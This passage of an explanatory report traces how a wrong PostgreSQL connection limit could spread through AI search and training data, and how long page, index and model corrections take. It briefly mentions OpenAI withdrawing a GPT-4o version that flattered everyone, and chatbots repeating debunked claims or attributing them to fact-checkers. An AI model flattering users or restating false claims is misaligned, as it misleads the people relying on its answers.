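Of 1,528 runs, 79.6% collapsed, meaning that the ten answers became nearly identical. When collapsed runs involved questions that compare things, such as the best restaurants in a city, all ten answers listed the same items. When they involved more general advice, every pair of answers that Druck and Smith sampled contained the same advice in different words. The search version is the most realistic because the new articles had to compete for a place in the results. Between 74% and 83% of its runs collapsed, depending on the set of questions. The answers did not collapse when Druck and Smith added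 no self-written articles.

Replacing one original source with a self-written article was enough to collapse 22.8% of the comparison questions, compared with 28.7% after a full replacement. The likely reason is that the models cited 38.9% of the self-written articles, but only 9.4% of the other AI-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Among pages that a model had given top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the gap was smaller but still large, at 38.2% against 13.3%.

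If adoption rises in the same proportion as citation, this preference could push an error past the threshold. An R of 0.5 would rise to about 1.4 when the reader and the writer are the same model. Adoption may not rise that much, because a model can cite a page without accepting a number from it.

The simulations don't give a speed, because a round has no length in days. If each round took four days, the 30 rounds of Search would take four months, but on the real web somebody would have to post every article and a crawler would have to find it. Druck and Smith also left out the new pages that other people would publish in the meantime.

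The simulations also don't measure error. They count ten answers that all name the same restaurants as a collapse, even if the restaurants are excellent, and a model that graded the references rated the self-written articles as accurate as the originals. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a marketing firm that tracks the prompts people give to AI systems and so has a commercial interest in how those systems choose their sources. They published their raw data, which makes the results easier to check.

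When Druck and Smith ran the same question about the best Twitch streamers nine times, different names survived each time. This is still relevant to factual mistakes, because when several answers are circulating and none is clearly better supported, the one that survives may simply be one that somebody published early.

### Model collapse through retraining

A better-known counterpart to the training route is model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline in a model's performance when each generation trains on more and more text from earlier ones. Part of the cause is sampling. Druck and Smith give the example of rolling a fair die ten times without getting a 2, which has about a 16% chance. A die reweighted to match those ten rolls would never produce a 2 again. In the same way, a rare phrase or fact missing from one model's output can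 be missing from the next model. Models also fit their training data imperfectly, and those errors add up over the generations.

The outcome depends on what happens to the older data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) distinguishes between replacing all the training data with the latest model's output, which can lead to unlimited decline, and adding that output to everything collected before. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the remaining share of real data, the quality of the first model, and the growth of the dataset among the main factors. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes disagreement about whether adding data prevents collapse or only delays it. AI companies keep large amounts of older text, so their situation is closer to adding than to replacing.

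Model collapse is a poor guide to how the wrong connection limit would spread. Collapse is a gradual loss of variety, and with 150 days between cutoffs, five generations would take about two years. A specific error can spread in one generation, without any general decline, if enough pages repeat it. Collapse could even remove a rare error, because it removes rare statements whether they are correct or wrong.

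### How retrieval feeds training

The two routes use the same web pages, so the estimates are not independent. On average, the how-to page has 75 days before the next cutoff, enough for 18 four-day retrieval cycles. Even with an R of 0.8, nearly all of the five expected pages would be online by then.

In the earlier pretraining example, a single page had a 25% chance of reaching the training data. With five pages, the chance that at least one gets in is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵), if the company's filters treat each page independently. The new pages are probably rewordings, so duplicate removal may keep all of them. If the blog had posted the page only eight days before the cutoff, there would have been time for two cycles and an average of 2.4 pages.

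Invented references already follow both routes. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of them listed in Google Scholar, where people and search tools can find them, and noted that AI companies often train on the same open-access papers. They did not test whether any model had learned a particular invented title.

Training can also restart the retrieval route. Once a new model gives the wrong limit from its weights, people may publish its answers, and the error on each new page can then spread through search. Suppose training has an R of 10 and retrieval an R of 0.8, so that the error would die out through retrieval alone. Each of the ten pages from training still leads to five in all, counting itself, so one training cycle produces 50 pages instead of ten, and the doubling time falls from 54 days to about 32.

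## Timing a correction on each route

A blog owner can correct a page in minutes, and a model that fetches the page live can then read the new text immediately. Google can hide an old search result within about a day but may take weeks to index the corrected text, and reworded copies on other sites may never change. An error in a model's weights can stay in use for more than a year after everyone has corrected their pages.

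### Correcting the original page

The stages of a correction add up in the same way as those of the error:

T(correction) = noticing + editing + recrawling + indexing + caches

Noticing may take longest, since the wrong connection limit causes no trouble until a busy day.

Google can also take longer to crawl a correction than it took to crawl the error. It found the how-to page through a new link on the blog's front page, which it visits daily, but it has to revisit the how-to page itself to find a correction. That can take weeks, as it did for Express Writers' page of facts. If Google returns to the how-to page every 30 days, the average wait is 15 to 30 days, whereas the error entered the index in about two days.

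The blog's owner can ask Google to recrawl the page sooner, but the usual wait of days to weeks still applies. Google accepts these requests only from people who manage the page. The owner can also use IndexNow to alert Bing and the other participating search engines.

Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* describes a quicker way to deal with the old search result. Owners can make two kinds of request, which usually take up to a day to process. The first hides the whole page from Google's results for about six months. Google may crawl the page during that period but won't show the new version, so an owner who has already changed 500 to 100 would be hiding the correction. The second erases only the snippet until Google next indexes the page. This is better for a corrected page because a snippet containing "500" is enough to expose an instance to the error. Until Google indexes the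 new text, however, the page can still appear in searches that match the old text.

Neither request is a permanent fix. A hidden page that nobody has corrected can return after six months, and a page with several addresses needs a request for each. For a permanent fix, Google suggests removing or changing the content, protecting it with a password, or adding a "noindex" tag, which marks the page for search engines to leave out. Google calls removing or changing the content the most secure option, since some other search engines ignore the tag.

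AI features may also drop a page later than ordinary results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) describes two examples from November 2024. In one, Lily Ray found an AI Overview that still showed text from a page whose owner had blocked crawlers, although the ordinary results no longer did. The text was gone about 24 hours later. In the other, AI Overviews still cited sites that Google had removed from its ordinary results as a penalty, and one of those links disappeared later the same day. Both observations are two years old, so the lag may have changed.

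Even after the index has the new text, a cache can serve the old text until its copy expires. Notes and configuration files that instances wrote from the old page don't expire, so somebody has to find and change them.

### Deleting the page or correcting it

Deleting the how-to page removes the error from one address but doesn't give instances the correct limit of 100. If a reworded copy exists, it may also show up in some searches that used to return the deleted page.

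Suppose the original and one copy each get 20% of the searches, and instances adopt the error half of the time they read it, so the error affects 20% of searches. If the owner deletes the original and half of its searches go to the copy, the copy gets 30% and the error affects 15%. If the owner corrects the original instead, the copy stays at 20% and the error affects 10%. That 10% could be lower, because an instance that opens both pages will see that they disagree.

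Deleting a page makes more sense when all of it is wrong. Ray's article was about an invented Google update, so she had no true version to put in its place.

The wording of a correction matters because a search tool may pick out the false claim without the sentence that rejects it. *Fact check*, an October 2024 roundup from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa attributed several false claims to the charity. When a user asked whether a recent display of the Northern Lights was natural, Alexa answered that a facility in Alaska had generated it and named fullfact.org as the source, though the page it seemed to be using had clearly rejected that claim. *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers*, also from Full Fact, reports that when the charity checked again on October 28, Alexa still gave a wrong answer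 about Anthony Fauci. When asked whether Apple would remove the app Telegram from iPhones, it now replied that it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

The how-to page should give the default limit as 100, ideally with a link to the official manual. A correction note can add the date and mention that an earlier version gave the wrong limit, without repeating the number. The drawback of leaving out "500" is that the note won't identify it as a known mistake for an instance that has encountered the figure elsewhere. If the owner wants to include it, the safest way is to give both numbers in one sentence and identify the wrong one.

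### Copies on other sites

An error in retrieval is quick to correct as long as only one page contains it, because one person can edit that page and one new crawl replaces the old text. Each copy on another site adds an owner who has to agree to change their copy.

The blog's owner also has to find the copies. An exact search for an unusual sentence finds word-for-word copies but misses rewordings, so it is better to search for the question, such as "PostgreSQL default connection limit", and look for pages that give 500 as the answer.

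Google's tools are of little help until the owner of a copy corrects or removes the error. The blog's owner can't request a recrawl of someone else's page or hide it with the removals tool. Anyone can use Refresh Outdated Content to report a result that no longer matches its page, but Google refuses the request if the reported text is still on the page.

Suppose each owner takes ten days on average to correct a copy, independently of the others, and the times vary at random. With m copies, the average wait for the last one is:

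10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) days

This is 10 days for one copy, 29 days for ten and 45 days for fifty. Some owners will never reply. If each of ten owners has a 90% chance of eventually correcting their page, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

A correction can stop the error from multiplying without reaching every copy. In the earlier calculation, R was 1.2 when each faulty page stayed in the results for 30 days. R is proportional to that time, so it falls below 1 if pages stay for less than 25 days on average, and to 0.4 if they stay for 10. But the average covers the copies as well as the original, so correcting only the original may not be enough.

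### How soon chatbots' answers change

From February 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published a fact check on each one, then asked again afterwards to see whether the answers had changed. The claims concerned subjects such as AI-generated images, wars and the royal family. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors. Days later, the chatbots answered some of these questions correctly but still got others wrong. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer API instead of ChatGPT itself. This matters because a developer can run a model without a search tool, and such a model couldn't have found the fact check.

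The analysis shows that publishing a correction doesn't reliably change the answer within days. The analysis is weaker evidence of how long a successful correction takes, because chatbots' answers vary even when nothing new has been published. If a chatbot is wrong half the time at random, half of the errors found in the first check will seem to be fixed in the second. Other people may also have published corrections in the meantime.

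Asking the same question repeatedly makes it easier to tell a lasting change from chance. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. Someone checking on the connection limit should therefore ask many times. Even after 30 right answers in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

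Delays also vary widely between individual cases. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes a video from October 2025 that Grok wrongly dated to 2017. Grok gave the right year two days later, but several politicians and influencers had already used the wrong one to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of lying. A slower case comes from a 2025 study in which the German broadcaster DW took part. An AI assistant still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. News sites had covered the change heavily, so a shortage of correct pages can't explain the error.

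No matter how long a correction has been online, it can't reach the instance's context if the search doesn't return it. In August 2025, Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reported tests with screenshots from misleading videos. The AI summaries repeated false claims about four of the videos, all of which Full Fact had already debunked. Google blamed the image search results, not the summaries.

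### Removing an error from the weights

Correcting web pages does not change a model that has already learned the error. The model's maker has several remedies, and developers and users have one, which is to supply the right information through retrieval.

| Remedy | Time | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | 2 to 3 days in documented cases | The error in the weights |
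| Withdraw the version | About a day for GPT-4o, once OpenAI began | Any error the previous version shares |
| Fine-tune again | About 2 to 10 weeks between updates | Possibly the same error in differently worded answers |
| Release a newly pretrained model | 4 to 6 months on average | Older models that are still in service |
| Retrieve a correct page | Minutes if a developer supplies it, days to weeks through search | The error in the weights, and any session that doesn't search |

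A system prompt is the quickest way to fix one widespread problem, as when xAI told Grok not to look up its own identity. But it can't list every wrong number a model has learned. It also covers only the maker's own products, because developers who use the model through the API write their own instructions, where they can add the right connection limit.

Withdrawing a new version replaces the weights, but users lose all of that version's improvements. A developer might do this for a model that flatters everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but is unlikely to do it for an error about one database setting.

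Further fine-tuning might fix the answer to one question without fixing the rest. The same problem occurs in knowledge editing, a research method for changing a chosen fact in a model. *SAKE* (2025) lists three tests of an edit: the model gives the new answer to the original question, gives it when the question is reworded, and still answers unrelated questions as before. It cites criticism that weight-editing methods tend to fit the original question too closely. A model edited this way might answer 100 when asked for the default limit but still use 500 when it writes a configuration file. *AKEW* (2024) found that the editing methods of the time commonly struggled when the new fact came as ordinary text instead of a neat statement, though newer methods may do better.

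A new pretrained model takes about as long to learn the correction as its predecessor took to learn the error. The new training data may also still contain the old page, like the outdated Wikipedia articles that Cheng and colleagues found.

Retrieval can override a learned error without any of these waits, but only if the instance searches and trusts what it finds. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models checking claims from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Web search helped unevenly, and giving the models selected, high-quality evidence helped most. For the connection limit, this means putting the relevant page of the official manual into the context instead of relying on a search to find it.

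A chatbot may state a correct fact and still repeat an outdated one that conflicts with it. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes an answer in which Microsoft's Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but still called him the current pope. The date may have come from a search and the outdated claim from the model's weights, though the answer alone isn't enough to confirm this.

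### How long an old model stays in service

An old model can stay in use after a new one is released. Anthropic says it will retire Claude Fable 5, whose training data ends in January 2026, no sooner than June 9, 2027. Suppose the company blog had posted the how-to page in early January 2026 and corrected it on February 15. If Fable 5 had learned the wrong limit, it could keep repeating the error for at least 479 days after the correction.

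Fewer sessions will probably use the model by then, since Anthropic already lists it as legacy. But moving to a newer model helps only if its training data includes the correction. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have a cutoff of June 2026, so a correction made in July would have missed all four. Models with downloadable weights may stay in use even longer, because people can keep running their own copies after the maker has replaced them.

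### A timetable for the how-to page

Suppose someone at the company discovers the mistake this morning. The blog's owner could work in this order:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| First day | Save the old version, change 500 to 100 and link to the official manual |
| | Clear Google's snippet, request a recrawl and send an IndexNow notice |
| | Correct any notes and configuration files based on the page |
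| | Search for copies and write to their owners |
| First week | Check the server log to see which crawlers have come back |
| | Ask several assistants for the limit every day, in new chats |
| | Report outdated Google results for copies that their owners have corrected |
| Before the next training cutoff | Write again to owners who haven't replied |
| | Keep the corrected page open to training crawlers |

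The configuration files should be corrected on the first day because they can cause an outage whatever happens to the search results. Writing to other owners early also helps, because their replies are likely to take longer than any step the blog's owner controls.

Outsiders don't know the date of the next cutoff, but they can estimate the chance of missing it. If a company's cutoffs are 150 days apart and today could be any day in that interval, the chance of a cutoff is about 5% in the next week and 20% in the next 30 days. With two such companies on unrelated schedules, the chance of at least one cutoff within 30 days is 36%. A copy that stays wrong for a month will therefore probably be gone before either cutoff, but the risk is large enough to justify a second letter.

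If the page had been online for 60 days before anyone noticed the error, each company had a 40% chance of reaching a training cutoff in that time. A correction can't change the data a model has already been trained on. Blocking training crawlers now could make matters worse. OpenAI, for example, may already have collected the old version, and blocking GPTBot would stop that crawler from collecting the corrected one.
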